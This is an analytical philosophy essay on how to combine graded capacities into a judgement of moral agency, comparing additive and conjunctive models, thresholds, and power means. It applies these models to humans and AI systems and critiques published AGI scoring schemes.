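Removing a condition from a conjunctive list can only let more beings qualify. Justifying the removal requires showing that the remaining conditions don't implicitly depend on the removed one and that it isn't a requirement in its own right. Semler tries to show both in a detailed argument against requiring consciousness.

She means phenomenal consciousness, which a being has if there is something it is like to be in its mental states. She removes only the requirement that a moral agent feel anything, and still requires access consciousness, meaning that information must be available for uses such as memory and reasoning.

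She says that action, the first of her four capacities, needs beliefs, desires and intentions, and that these don't have to feel like anything. Someone can believe that Switzerland is a country, or want a marker to write on a whiteboard, without any accompanying experience.

Pain is a harder case among the moral concepts, since knowing what pain is seems to include knowing how it feels. Semler replies that we don't feel other people's pain when we think about it. A being that knew everything about pain except how it feels would know that those in pain want it to stop and that causing it is bad. She thinks this is enough for it to know its obligations.

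For responsiveness, she argues that a being could identify pain from its correlates in the brain and count it as a reason against an act. For understanding, she borrows a list of abilities from the philosopher Alison Hills, such as following an explanation of why something is wrong, explaining it in one's own words, and drawing the right conclusion in a similar case. These abilities seem to require reasoning but not feeling.

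Véliz objects that a moral agent must feel the pull of moral reasons. Semler answers that this mistakes what usually happens in humans for what has to happen. People sometimes do the right thing when their feelings pull the other way. If we learned that someone had made a series of careful moral decisions without feeling the pull of moral reasons, we would not call her unresponsive to reasons.

Another of Véliz's points is harder to answer. She accepts that we can empathise with others without having felt every kind of pain, but she thinks a moral agent needs some sense of what pleasure and pain are. Semler's examples of understanding without experience include people who have never been refugees but see why being one matters morally, and people who don't know what an octopus's suffering is like but see that it is wrong to cause it. These examples show that conscious people can understand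 things they haven't experienced, but not that a being with no experience at all could.

Semler replies that having felt ordinary sadness doesn't enable a person to understand depression, so the understanding can't come from extrapolating from one's own feelings. But having felt sadness could still be necessary for understanding depression, even if it isn't sufficient. She also replies that the information moral understanding requires can be obtained without feeling, but that is what Véliz disputes. Semler concedes that no existing being has moral understanding without consciousness and that her claim is partly speculative. She has shown that a consciousness requirement needs more support than it usually gets. She has also shown that it would add to the other four conditions rather than just spell them out, though whether it belongs on the list remains open.

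### Long lists and disputed floors

Each added condition can only exclude candidates, so a long enough list would leave no moral agents. Semler cites a definition by Wallach and the philosopher Shannon Vallor that requires moral agents to understand moral life in a holistic and richly embodied way, and she doubts that most humans understand it that deeply. A condition that many ordinary adults fail can't be necessary for moral agency, because ordinary adults are the standard example of moral agents.

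This check finds conditions that are too demanding for humans, but it misses those that merely reflect what humans are like, because every ordinary adult meets them. A list that included being alive, or having grown up among other people, would fit all the clear cases and exclude every machine without giving a reason. For conditions like these, we have to ask whether they are part of moral agency or only its usual cause.

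Adding a required capacity doesn't always exclude more beings. Understanding why an act is wrong already requires the concept of wrongness, so dropping moral concepts from Semler's list wouldn't change which beings qualify as moral agents.

Much of the remaining disagreement is about how much of a necessary capacity is enough. The philosopher Raffaele Rodogno and Semler both think moral agency requires moral concepts, but Rodogno thinks nobody fully grasps wrongness without moral emotions. He compares a person without them to a blind woman who identifies colours with a device and misses some of the connections between colours and moods. Semler thinks this woman still has the concept of red, since nobody possesses any concept completely.

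A critic can therefore say that the conjunctive model replaces arbitrary weights with arbitrary floors. This is partly right, since none of these accounts gives a number for any floor. But a floor can be justified in a way that a weight can't, because we can use cases to ask how much recognition of reasons a being needs in order to act for them, without deciding how much recognition counts relative to planning.

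### Uncertainty about several conditions at once

Anyone assessing an unfamiliar being will be unsure whether it meets each condition, and under the conjunctive model these doubts compound. Suppose there are four conditions, the being is 70% likely to meet each, and the four are independent. The probability that it meets all four is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 0.24. So it would be a mistake to conclude that the being is probably a moral agent because it probably meets each condition.

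The table shows the probability of meeting every condition when the conditions are independent.

| Probability of meeting each condition | Two conditions | Four conditions | Six conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.24 | 0.12 |
| 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.41 | 0.26 |
| 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.66 | 0.53 |
| 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.74 |

With four independent conditions, each has to be about 84% likely before the being is as likely as not to be a moral agent.

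The probability of meeting all four conditions is higher if the capacities tend to occur together. Suppose the being has a 50% chance of having a general grasp of other people's interests. If it does, it is 95% likely to meet each condition, and if it doesn't, it is 45% likely to, independently of the others in both cases. Each condition is still 70% likely overall, but the probability of meeting all four rises to about 0.43. If the conditions always held or failed together, it would be 0.70, the highest it can be. If strength in one capacity tended to come with weakness in another, it could fall below 0.24.

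Overlapping conditions are one source of correlation. If a being can't have moral understanding without moral concepts, and each has a probability of 70%, then multiplying by 0.7 for both counts some of the same doubt twice. If the other two conditions are independent, the probability of meeting all four is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 0.34. Listing a capacity twice therefore doesn't change who is a moral agent, but it can make an estimate of the probability too low.

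The same method works when it is uncertain whether a condition belongs on the list. Suppose someone thinks it 50% likely that moral agency requires consciousness, and 20% likely that a certain being is conscious. The probability that consciousness is required and the being lacks it is then 0.5 × 0.8, or 0.40, so the probability that the being passes this condition is 0.60. If this is independent of the other four conditions, the overall probability falls from 0.24 to 0.14. It would be 0.05 for someone certain that moral agency requires consciousness, and 0.24 for someone certain that it doesn't.

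## Thresholds: from degrees to a yes or no

Reasoning, self-governance and the other capacities come in degrees, but people mostly use "moral agent" as a yes-or-no term. For example, we ask a neighbour to explain why he broke a promise, but not his cat to explain why it killed a bird. Turning degrees into a yes or no requires a cut-off. The additive model sets one cut-off for the total (0.60 in the invented example), and the conjunctive model sets one for each dimension (0.35 in the same example).

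### One cut on the total, or one on each dimension

A threshold on the total applies after the scores have been combined, so a high score on one dimension can still make up for a low score on another. Floors, which set a minimum for each dimension, apply before the scores are combined. They turn each score into a pass or a fail, so a high score cannot offset a low one.

A high enough threshold on the total can act like a set of floors, because a being with one very low score can't reach it. If a dimension has weight w, the other dimensions can contribute at most 1 − w. A threshold T therefore requires a score on that dimension of at least

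(T − (1 − w)) / w

whenever this is above zero. With five equal weights of 0.20 and a threshold of 0.60, the result is −1, so there is no minimum on any single dimension. To guarantee 0.35 on every dimension, the threshold would have to be 0.87. But then a being that scored 0.85 on everything would fail, even though it clears each floor by 0.50. Raising the threshold is a clumsy way to get floors, because it also excludes beings with no serious weakness.

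### Rawls's range property

The best-known defence of a yes-or-no status based on graded capacities comes from political philosophy. In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls (1999) argues that moral persons have a claim to equal justice, including the same basic rights as everyone else. Moral persons are capable of having a conception of their own good, expressed in a rational plan of life, and a sense of justice, which is a normally effective desire to act on principles of justice. They need these capacities only to a minimum degree, which Rawls thinks the overwhelming majority of people reach.

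People above the minimum still differ in how much of these capacities they have. Rawls answers that their equality rests on a *range property*, the property of falling somewhere within a range. Points inside a circle have different coordinates, but they are all equally inside it. Similarly, someone with an exceptional sense of justice may make a better judge and receive the benefits of the job, but she has no more basic liberty than anyone else.

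Rawls's idea of a range property explains how a status can be equal, but it doesn't favour a separate minimum for each capacity over a threshold on the total. If we plot two capacities on a plane, the points above a downward-sloping line share a range property, and a being near that line can make up for less of one capacity with more of the other. The points that exceed a minimum on each capacity also share a range property, but there more of one capacity can't make up for too little of the other. Rawls seems to require both of his own two capacities, although he claims only that having both is sufficient for equal justice and leaves open whether it is necessary.

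Rawls is also explaining who has a claim to justice, not who is responsible for what they do. He counts capacities that a being has yet to develop, so infants have full protection. Nobody would hold an infant responsible on that basis, so moral agency has to depend on capacities a being already has. The same threshold structure still applies, and everyone above the minimum would be a moral agent to the same degree.

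### Arneson's objection

Arneson (1999), in *What, If Anything, Renders All Humans Morally Equal?*, raises two objections to Rawls's minimum. First, Rawls doesn't say where it lies, and Arneson sees no place to put it that wouldn't be arbitrary. Second, if a sense of justice matters enough to give someone the status, it's unclear why having more of it shouldn't give them a higher one. Arneson compares this to a society that values height and makes everyone over six feet a first-class citizen. If height is what counts, why doesn't someone much taller outrank someone barely over six feet?

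*Arbitrariness and the threshold for moral status* cites Warren, Korsgaard and Kagan among the many philosophers who have discussed the placement problem. The complaint about surplus is known as the variations objection. Floris (2023) writes in *Contingency arbitrariness and the basis of moral equality* that people who appeal to range properties still have to explain why variations above the threshold don't matter.

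Arneson considers replacing the thin line with a thick one. Beings below the thick line are definitely not persons, beings above it definitely are, and those within it are near-persons. The line can be thick enough that the difference between beings at its two edges clearly matters. But this doesn't help with surplus, because the difference between a person just above the line and a saintly genius might matter just as much.

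Another solution is to find a capacity that beings simply have or lack. Kant's followers might suggest the capacity to set oneself ends. Arneson imagines a being that sets an end only three times in its life, once a decade, and each time the end is to eat lunch. It has the capacity, but it hardly seems to be a person. The capacity that matters is setting sensible ends at a reasonable pace and in response to reasons, and that comes in degrees.

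Harry Frankfurt's proposal, that persons have desires about which of their own desires should move them to act, runs into a similar problem. Arneson describes deer that occasionally feel a brief revulsion at their urge to graze and will it to stop. These deer meet Frankfurt's condition but don't seem to deserve a different status from other deer.

The height analogy is weaker against moral agency than against equal rights, because requiring a minimum capacity can serve a purpose. A fairground ride may require riders to be 1.2 metres tall because the safety bar doesn't hold smaller children. The limit is therefore not arbitrary, give or take a few centimetres, and a tall adult has no greater right to ride. Likewise, if calling someone a moral agent means that we can reasonably ask her to answer for what she does, she needs enough capacity for the question to make sense. Someone with more insight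 may give a better answer, but we can reasonably ask anyone who has enough capacity.

This reply works only if the purpose is satisfied at some point, as it is with the safety bar. Arneson could say that more insight keeps increasing how much we can expect of someone. That seems right, and it is a reason to expect more of her and to blame her more when she fails, but it is not obviously a reason to call her more of a moral agent.

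### Carter's opacity respect

Carter (2021), in *Basic Equality Revisited*, gives a different reason for ignoring the surplus. In his view, respecting people involves not acting on assessments of their basic capacities as agents, provided those capacities are above a minimum. This "opacity respect" doesn't require believing that people's capacities are equal. Being within the range is a real fact that depends on the underlying scores, and there can be good reasons to act on that fact alone. A police officer at a traffic stop checks that the driver has a licence, not how well she did in the test.

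Carter's reason comes from how we should treat persons, so it doesn't depend on finding a point on the scale where extra capacity stops being valuable. This is a good answer to Arneson's complaint about surplus. But it doesn't establish where the minimum lies, and somebody has to examine a being's capacities to find out whether it is above that minimum, so opacity respect can't settle the status of a being we are unsure about.

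Opacity respect also fits awkwardly with blame, because people who blame each other often consider more than whether someone meets the threshold. Coates and Swenson's 14-year-old robber is less to blame than the adult because she grasps fewer moral reasons, and we can't judge that without assessing her capacities. In *Opacity Respect, Bureaucracy and Philanthropy*, Carter (2019) responds to a similar worry, that his account rules out many everyday assessments of other people. He distinguishes two versions. In one, only the state must show its citizens opacity respect. In the other, individuals must show it for basic capacities, and the state must also show it for certain non-basic ones. The state-only version would let friends make allowances for one another, but it seems to count against a court that reduces a sentence because the offender, though responsible, understood less than most people.

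### Floridi and Sanders on levels of description

Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, avoid measuring capacities such as moral understanding at all. They propose three guidelines for counting something as an agent:

- *Interactivity* is responding to a stimulus by changing state.
- *Autonomy* is changing state without a stimulus.
- *Adaptability* is changing the rules by which one changes state.

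Whether a system counts as interactive, autonomous and adaptable depends on the level of abstraction, which is the set of features an observer chooses to track. Suppose a heating system learns when a family is at home. Someone who tracks only the temperature and the time sees it respond to cold, come on by itself in the morning, and adjust its schedule when the family's routine changes, so at that level it is an agent. An engineer who tracks the code sees a fixed procedure updating a table of numbers, so at her level the system isn't adaptable.

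Floridi and Sanders use a threshold to separate good agents from evil ones, not agents from non-agents. It applies to the observable features of what the agent does. If the threshold for the heating system is that the house must never fall below 16 degrees, the system is morally good as long as it always meets this requirement, and morally evil if it fails even once, however often it succeeded before. This rule is conjunctive because every action must meet the threshold, but it combines actions instead of capacities.

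Floridi and Sanders separate morality from responsibility, so calling a heating system "evil" in their sense doesn't imply that anyone should blame it. They argue that a moral agent need not have free will, mental states or responsibility, and that animals and organisations can qualify.

The obvious objection is that this view changes what "moral agent" means, since a heating system can meet the three guidelines without being able to act for moral reasons. *A Normative Approach to Artificial Moral Agency* (Behdadi and Munthe 2020) treats the view as a proposal to reform the concept. The argument for reform is that we have no direct access to other people's mental states and rely on observable features when we treat each other as moral agents, so those features must be what moral agency involves.

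Behdadi and Munthe describe a reply from Johansson, who accepts that we have no direct access to mental states but keeps the traditional concept of moral agency. On this view, if something shows the features we normally take as signs of the right mental states, we should treat it as if it had them, so the lack of direct access doesn't force us to redefine moral agency. Similarly, a doctor who can diagnose an infection only from its symptoms doesn't have to define the infection as those symptoms.

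Critics have also used the same levels of abstraction to show how computers differ from human moral agents. *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* (2008) does this and considers whether a program that rewrites itself could become so autonomous that its designer is no longer responsible for it. Grodzinsky and colleagues, whom Behdadi and Munthe quote, say it could not, because the designer's constraints still shape how the program changes.

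### Thresholds that move with the stakes

The cut-offs so far have been fixed, but in *Deciding for Others*, the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock argue that the competence a patient needs to make a medical decision depends on the risks of the choice. A patient needs little understanding to accept a safe and effective treatment, and much more to refuse it if refusing would probably kill him. So the same patient could be competent to accept the treatment but not to refuse it.

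Some critics doubt this, because accepting and refusing are two answers to one question and seem to require the same understanding. They suggest that high stakes should change how sure doctors need to be that a patient has enough ability, not how much ability the patient needs. Suppose the floor for understanding is 0.35, and a quick assessment puts a patient at 0.45, give or take 0.15. That may be good enough if he is accepting a flu vaccine. If he is refusing life-saving surgery, the doctors should test him again, but the floor is still 0.35.

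Buchanan and Brock ask whose choices others should respect, which is a different question from who is to blame. If the floor for moral agency rose with the harm an act causes, a ten-year-old might be responsible for stealing sweets but not for burning down a house. A fixed requirement explains this plausible result just as well, because she has to understand what she is doing, and a house fire is harder for a child to understand than a theft. A rising floor could also wrongly exempt an adult with limited capacities for a murder, even though he fully understands that killing is wrong, while still holding him responsible for shoplifting.

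The case is stronger for letting the cut-off depend on how people will use the answer. Rawls admits that the minimum for moral personality is vague and thinks it best to settle it in the context of definite moral problems, though he warns against concluding that basic rights should vary with capacity. Behdadi and Munthe go further and would stop looking for the conditions of moral agency. They would ask instead how far artificial entities should take part in practices whose participants are normally assumed to be moral agents, such as holding someone responsible. Different practices could then have different thresholds. A being might qualify for reproach but not punishment, and "moral agent" would no longer name a single status.

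### Minimal and full moral agency

Another response is to distinguish two statuses, minimal and full moral agency. Glebova and Perova (2023), in *Moral Agency Conditions*, start from an encyclopedia entry that gives a weak and a strong reading of "moral agent". On the weak reading, an agent need only be able to conform to some external requirements of morality, which a computer might do. The strong reading, which comes from Kant, also requires the ability to rise above one's feelings and act for the sake of the moral law.

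Glebova and Perova describe children as limited moral agents. A child only partly meets the conditions of control, motive and knowledge. Adults expect her not to hurt people, yet they share control over what she does, and a stranger with a complaint will go to her parents. Glebova and Perova also count people with mental illness as limited agents, for somewhat different reasons, and call artificial intelligence a quasi-moral agent.

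"Minimal" can therefore mean at least three things: meeting every condition at a lower level, as a child does; meeting fewer conditions, as on the weak reading; or, under the additive model, reaching a lower total. The table applies each meaning to profiles A and B, the amoral specialist, and a hypothetical child who scores 0.30 on all five dimensions.

| Being | Lower floors (0.25 on every dimension) | Fewer conditions (0.35 on all but self-governance) | Lower total (average of 0.45) |
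|---|---|---|---|
| A | No | Yes | Yes |
| B | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Child | Yes | No | No |
| Amoral specialist | No | No | Yes |

Lower floors admit the child but not the specialist, while a lower total admits only the specialist. Lowering the total further, to 0.30, would admit the child, but it would also admit a being with 1.00 on reasoning, 0.50 on efficacy and nothing else. If minimal agency is meant to describe someone on the way to being a full moral agent, lower floors fit best, because the child already has some of everything she will need. Dropping conditions describes a different kind of being, which may never develop the missing capacity. Anyone who calls a being a minimal moral agent should say which of these they mean.

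### Borderline cases and small differences

A second status doesn't remove the problem of small differences. Ebert, writing about moral status, objects that a threshold ties a momentous difference in status to an insignificant difference in capacity. Jeff McMahan has proposed an intermediate status in response, and Ebert argues that this fails. Adding a status divides one large jump into two smaller ones, but then both lines need to be justified. Ebert concludes that equal status must rest on something a being either has or lacks, and tentatively suggests phenomenal consciousness. Moral agency can't rest on phenomenal consciousness, since dogs are very probably conscious and are not moral agents.

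Vague cut-offs are more realistic. Suppose each cut-off is a grey zone extending 0.10 either side of its number. On the additive model the zone runs from 0.50 to 0.70, so A, with an average of 0.61, becomes borderline, while B, with 0.46, is still clearly not a moral agent. On the conjunctive model the zone runs from 0.25 to 0.45 on each dimension. A clearly fails because it scores 0.20 on self-governance, and B is borderline because it scores 0.40 on both planning and self-governance. The child is borderline too.

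Grey zones also have different effects under the two models. Under the conjunctive model, a being that clearly fails on one dimension is clearly not a moral agent. It is clearly a moral agent only if it is clearly above the grey zone on every dimension, so each added dimension is another on which it could be borderline. Under the additive model, a being can be borderline on several dimensions and still clearly be a moral agent if its other scores are high enough.

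Vagueness makes the line less sharp, but a being clearly above it still has a status that a being clearly below it lacks. How much this matters depends on what comes with the status. For Rawls, everyone above the minimum has all the basic rights, so the jump is as large as it could be. The jump can be smaller for moral agency if, as Fischer and Ravizza think, blameworthiness comes in degrees. If blameworthiness is close to zero just above the minimum and rises from there, a being that barely qualifies is treated almost the same as one that barely misses. Parents do something like this when they start asking a child why she hit her brother, years before they would seriously blame her for it. So I think Arneson's objection is a less serious problem for moral agency than for equal rights.

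Grading blame in this way complicates the conjunctive model, because it requires a measure of how far above the floors a being is. If blameworthiness depends on the smallest margin, a strength on one dimension still can't make up for a weakness on another. If it depends on the average margin, it can, but only in beings that have reached every floor.

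## Rules between the sum and the conjunction

Grading blame by an agent's average margin and grading it by the smallest margin are the two ends of a family of rules called power means. The rules differ only in their exponent, which sets how far a high score can make up for a low one.

### Power means

The power mean of n scores with exponent p is

M = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p)

The power mean raises each score to the power p, averages the results, and raises that average to the power 1/p, which returns it to the original scale. When p is 1, the result is the ordinary average. The formula is undefined when p is 0, because 1/0 has no value, but as p approaches 0 the result approaches the geometric mean, which is the nth root of the product of the n scores. When p is −1, the result is the harmonic mean, which is n divided by the sum of the scores' reciprocals. As p falls towards minus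 infinity, the result approaches the lowest score.

The table applies these rules to A, the strong reasoner with little self-governance, and B, who is middling on every dimension. The last column shows the lowest score a being could have on one of the five dimensions and still reach a total of 0.60 with perfect scores on the other four.

| Exponent | Rule | A | B | Lowest single score that can still reach 0.60 |
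|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary average | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0 |
| 0 | Geometric mean | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.08 |
| −1 | Harmonic mean | 0.445 | 0.455 | 0.23 |
| −∞ | Lowest score | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.60 |

A's total drops as the exponent falls because its scores are far apart, while B's barely changes until the last row. The order reverses at an exponent of about −0.88, just before the harmonic mean. So the geometric mean, which people often choose because it penalises weaknesses, still puts A clearly ahead. Ranking B as more of a moral agent than A requires a stricter rule, such as the harmonic mean.

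The exponent changes how much a gain in one capacity counts relative to a gain in another. In an equally weighted sum, a gain of 0.01 in self-governance always raises the overall score as much as a gain of 0.01 in reasoning. In the geometric mean, a small gain counts for more in a capacity with a low score. A scores 0.20 on self-governance and 0.95 on reasoning, so a small gain in self-governance raises its geometric mean 4.75 times as much as the same gain in reasoning, and its harmonic mean about 23 times as much.

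With an exponent of 0 or below, a single zero makes the mean zero. The amoral specialist, who is perfect on three dimensions and scores zero on the two moral ones, gets 0.60 on the average and 0 on the geometric mean. Unlike any additive rule, these means also let extra reasoning raise the score of a being with a normal grasp of moral reasons while adding nothing to the score of a being with no moral concepts.

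The protection is weaker just above zero. If the specialist scored 0.15 on each moral dimension, its geometric mean would be 0.47, slightly higher than B's, but its harmonic mean would be only 0.31.

These rules also need more from the measurements than an average does. A geometric mean doesn't need the dimensions to share a unit, because doubling every being's planning score leaves the ranking unchanged, but it does need a true zero on each dimension. Moral responsiveness plausibly has one, since a being can fail to recognise any moral reason. A ratio scale also requires that one being can be twice as responsive as another, which is less clear.

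### Scoring general intelligence

Researchers have argued over this choice using real scores, but for general intelligence rather than moral agency. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as a well-educated adult's. It uses ten domains from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human abilities that psychologists built from a century of test results. Each domain is worth 10 points, and the points add up to a score out of 100.

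| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 5 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **58** |

The total for GPT-5 is probably one point too high. The summary table lists 5 for working memory, but the detailed scores for that domain add up to 4. The discussion at the end of the same paper gives a total of 57%, as do the website of Hendrycks and colleagues and *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025), an article co-written by one of the paper's co-authors. Nothing below depends on the extra point.

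Fourati applies power means to these scores, with each domain as a percentage of its maximum. GPT-5 gets 50% at an exponent of 0.5, 16% on the geometric mean (exponent 0) and 0% on the harmonic mean (exponent −1). GPT-4, which scores zero in four domains, rounds to 0% on the geometric mean. Fourati prefers to summarize each model by its average score as the exponent runs from −1 to 1, which is 24% for GPT-5 and 7% for GPT-4.

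But GPT-5 also has a zero, for storing long-term memories, so its geometric mean should be exactly 0. It comes out at 16% because Fourati replaces every zero with a tiny constant, one millionth, which he describes as a minimal detectable competence. The size of that constant decides the result:

| Value used in place of zero | GPT-5's geometric mean |
|---|---|
| 1% | 39% |
| 0.1% | 31% |
| One millionth (0.0001%) | 16% |
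| One billionth (0.0000001%) | 8% |
| Exactly 0 | 0% |

With ten domains, making the constant a thousand times smaller halves the result. No test could tell a millionth of human proficiency from a billionth, so the 16% doesn't measure anything. Fourati's formula also puts the scores on a scale from 0 to 100, where a constant of one millionth would give about 10%, so he must have calculated the 16% with scores from 0 to 1.

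The geometric mean of the nine domains other than memory storage is 59%, not far below their average of 64%. So the drop from GPT-5's overall average of 58% to its geometric mean of 16% is almost entirely due to one zero, and is a poor measure of how uneven the other scores are. In a simulation, Fourati raises memory storage to 30% and changes nothing else. By the same formula, this takes the geometric mean to 55%, while the average rises only from 58% to 61%.

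The summary score of 24% is less affected, since it would be about 22% with a true zero. But it depends on the range of exponents averaged over. A range of 0 to 1 would give GPT-5 about 46%, and a range of −3 to 1 about 12%. Fourati has sensible reasons for avoiding the extremes, because a score equal to the weakest domain changes only when that domain improves, and the ordinary average can hide a complete failure. These reasons support using a moderate range but don't determine which one.

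Fourati also points out that 24% is closer than 58% to GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, a set of reasoning puzzles of which two versions of the model solved about 18% and 10%. This is weak support, because a percentage of puzzles solved and a percentage of human proficiency are in different units, and a harder set of puzzles would have favoured a stricter exponent.

His second data set is a better illustration because it has no zeros, so no invented constant affects the result. It gives results for four models from 2025 on 17 benchmarks. GPT-5.1 leads Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 58.2% to 56.5% on the ordinary average, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 leads by 42.3% to 39.7% on the geometric mean. The order reverses, as it did for A and B, mainly because GPT-5.1 got 3.5% on a test of understanding what is on a computer screen, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 36.2%.

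### What the additive side concedes

Hendrycks and colleagues defend the sum less strongly than Fourati's criticism might suggest. They say a simple sum can hide critical failures, and that a system that scored 90% overall but zero on memory storage would suffer from a kind of amnesia. They therefore recommend reporting the whole profile along with the total.

Their definition is also less additive than their score. Only a total of 100% counts as AGI, which requires full marks in every domain, so at that threshold the sum gives the same result as the conjunctive model. Below it, the sum measures progress. Khoja and Hiscott use a slightly looser cut-off of 95%. With ten equal weights, this requires at least 50% in every domain, so a system that scores zero for memory storage cannot qualify. That fits their remark that a system is "arguably only as strong as its weakest link".

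Khoja estimated a 50% chance that a model would score above 95% by the end of 2028 and an 80% chance by the end of 2030, and has since said that newer models made him more confident. But in August 2026 the website still listed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. Models have improved a great deal since those two, so the scores are useful for comparing rules but not for judging current systems.

The weights are as open to dispute as the exponent. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that their weights are one of many reasonable choices, and they deliberately leave out physical abilities because they want to measure the mind. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) starts from the same psychological theory but gives half of the total to sensorimotor ability and half to the average of four cognitive abilities. A system with perfect cognitive scores and no body would get 50% on that scale. *Definitional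 alignment before capability alignment* (2026) argues that the theory fixes the domains but leaves the weights and the combining rule to whoever applies it, who should disclose them.

One response is to leave the scores uncombined. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind framework, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) propose testing systems on ten cognitive faculties and reporting what percentage of a sample of adults the system outperforms on each. They do describe one landmark, scoring above the human median on all ten, that works like a set of floors.

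A floor at the median for every faculty would be far too high for moral agency, because most ordinary adults would fail it. If the ten faculties were independent, only about one adult in a thousand would be above the median on all of them. But people who are good at one tend to be good at others, so more would pass, though still fewer than half.

### Workarounds and genuine substitutes

Anyone choosing how much compensation to allow must first decide what counts as compensation. Hendrycks and colleagues call it a "capability contortion" when a system uses a strength to cover a weakness. For example, a model that can't store new memories can reread a very long record of its past conversations. They regard this as a workaround that makes the system look more general than it is, and say it doesn't scale to tasks that need weeks of accumulated context.

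A reply on the forum LessWrong, *a bad definition of agi*, questions why some of these workarounds count against a system and others don't. The definition it criticizes treats external search as a contortion, but apparently not chain of thought, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. Yet chain of thought uses a strength in writing to cover a weakness in logic. The reply finds no principled difference between the two, and argues that the real assumption is that a mind must be a single self-contained unit, as a human mind is.

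Burnell and colleagues test the system as a whole, including any built-in tools. They argue that the parts will become harder to separate, and that testing a model alone is less informative about how it will perform in use. They accept an awkward consequence, which they compare to concluding that a person becomes more intelligent when given a calculator.

The same question arises for moral agency. The man who leaves his bank cards at home governs himself fairly well if we score him with his plan in place, but not if we score his willpower alone. Neither score is simply the correct one, but a substitute deserves credit for the range of situations in which it does the job of the missing capacity, and that range can be quite narrow. His plan works when he walks past a shop, but fails when a friend offers to lend him money. Similarly, a long transcript can stand in for memory over an afternoon,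 but not over a month.

### A gate followed by a sum

Some rules between the two models don't use power means. One starts with a gate, a dimension that must be present before the others count. For Dung, minimal goal-directedness is such a gate. For moral agency, the gate could be responsiveness to moral reasons. A being that scored below 0.35 on it would have no moral agency. Any other being would get the average of its five scores and would need 0.60 to qualify as a moral agent.

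| Being | Responsiveness to moral reasons | Passes the gate? | Average | Moral agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | Yes | 0.61 | Yes |
| B | 0.50 | Yes | 0.46 | No |
| Amoral specialist | 0 | No | 0.60 | No |

This rule excludes the specialist but not A, whereas a floor on every dimension would exclude A too. It also makes explicit which capacity is necessary and which ones may trade off, so people can argue about each separately. If self-governance became a second gate at the same level, A would fail.

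A gate creates a sharp jump, however. A being with A's other scores and 0.34 for moral responsiveness would have no moral agency, but at 0.35 its reasoning would count in full and its total would be 0.60. Multiplying avoids the jump. The average of A's other four scores, about 0.66, times its 0.40 for moral responsiveness gives 0.27, and this figure falls smoothly to 0 as responsiveness does. Under this rule, the value of reasoning depends on how much moral sense the being has, which is what the functional argument for the weights seemed to require.

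### Counting conditions

Another rule counts the conditions a being meets and requires a minimum number. With floors of 0.35, B meets all five, A meets four and the amoral specialist meets three. Requiring all five is the conjunctive model, and requiring four would admit A as well as B.

Mary Anne Warren uses something like this for personhood in her 1973 article *On the Moral and Legal Status of Abortion*. She lists five traits central to personhood: consciousness, reasoning, self-motivated activity, the capacity to communicate on indefinitely many topics, and having a concept of oneself. She doesn't require all five. She thinks the first two may be enough, and that they are also good candidates for necessary conditions. Her argument needs only the claim that a being with none of the five is certainly not a person. This is a cautious way to use a count, since it decides the case of a being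 with none of the traits and leaves open the cases of beings with only some of them.

The economists Sabina Alkire and James Foster developed a method for measuring poverty that uses two cut-offs. The first determines whether a household is deprived in each dimension, and the second determines how many deprivations make the household poor. The global Multidimensional Poverty Index uses this method with ten weighted indicators. It counts people as poor if their household's deprivations add up to at least a third of the total weight. Having an undernourished member and a child out of school is enough to make a household poor, because each counts for a sixth of the total. Lacking five of the six basic living standards, such as electricity and clean water, is not enough by itself, because each counts for only an eighteenth.

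Like the conjunctive model, a count needs only ordered scores. It also ignores any surplus, so A's 0.95 for reasoning counts for no more than B's 0.50. But it lets one condition replace another. That makes sense for poverty, where different combinations of hardship can make a family poor. It makes less sense for moral agency, because a rule that requires any four of the five conditions would admit a being that meets all of them except responsiveness to moral reasons. A heavy enough weight on responsiveness would exclude that being, but only by making responsiveness a requirement, as in a weighted sum.

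### Mixtures

The United Nations Development Programme's Human Development Index, which combines health, education and income for each country, uses a rule between a plain average and a conjunction. It was an ordinary average of the three until 2010, when the Programme changed it to a geometric mean, partly so that a high income could no longer fully make up for poor health. A country with scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 has the same average, 0.70, as a country with 0.7 on everything, but its geometric mean is only 0.62.

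The economist Martin Ravallion objected to the trade-offs in the new formula. In a very poor country the income score is so low that a small rise in it can outweigh a substantial fall in life expectancy. With scores of 0.60 for health, 0.60 for education and 0.10 for income, raising income to 0.11 more than makes up for a drop in health to 0.55. So a rule meant to limit compensation allows more of it when the gain is in a very low score. The same would happen with moral agency. A's total on the geometric mean would stay about the same if its self-governance rose from 0.20 to 0.21 and its reasoning fell from 0.95 to 0.905, and it's hard to see why that would be the right exchange.

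The Varieties of Democracy project, or V-Dem, uses both addition and multiplication in its electoral democracy index. The index has five components: elected officials, the right to vote, clean elections, freedom of association and freedom of expression. Half of a country's score is a weighted average of these, which lets strong components compensate for weak ones, and half is their product, which is low if any component is low. With equal weights, a country with 0.9 on four components and 0 for clean elections would have an average of 0.72 and a product of 0, so its score would be 0.36.

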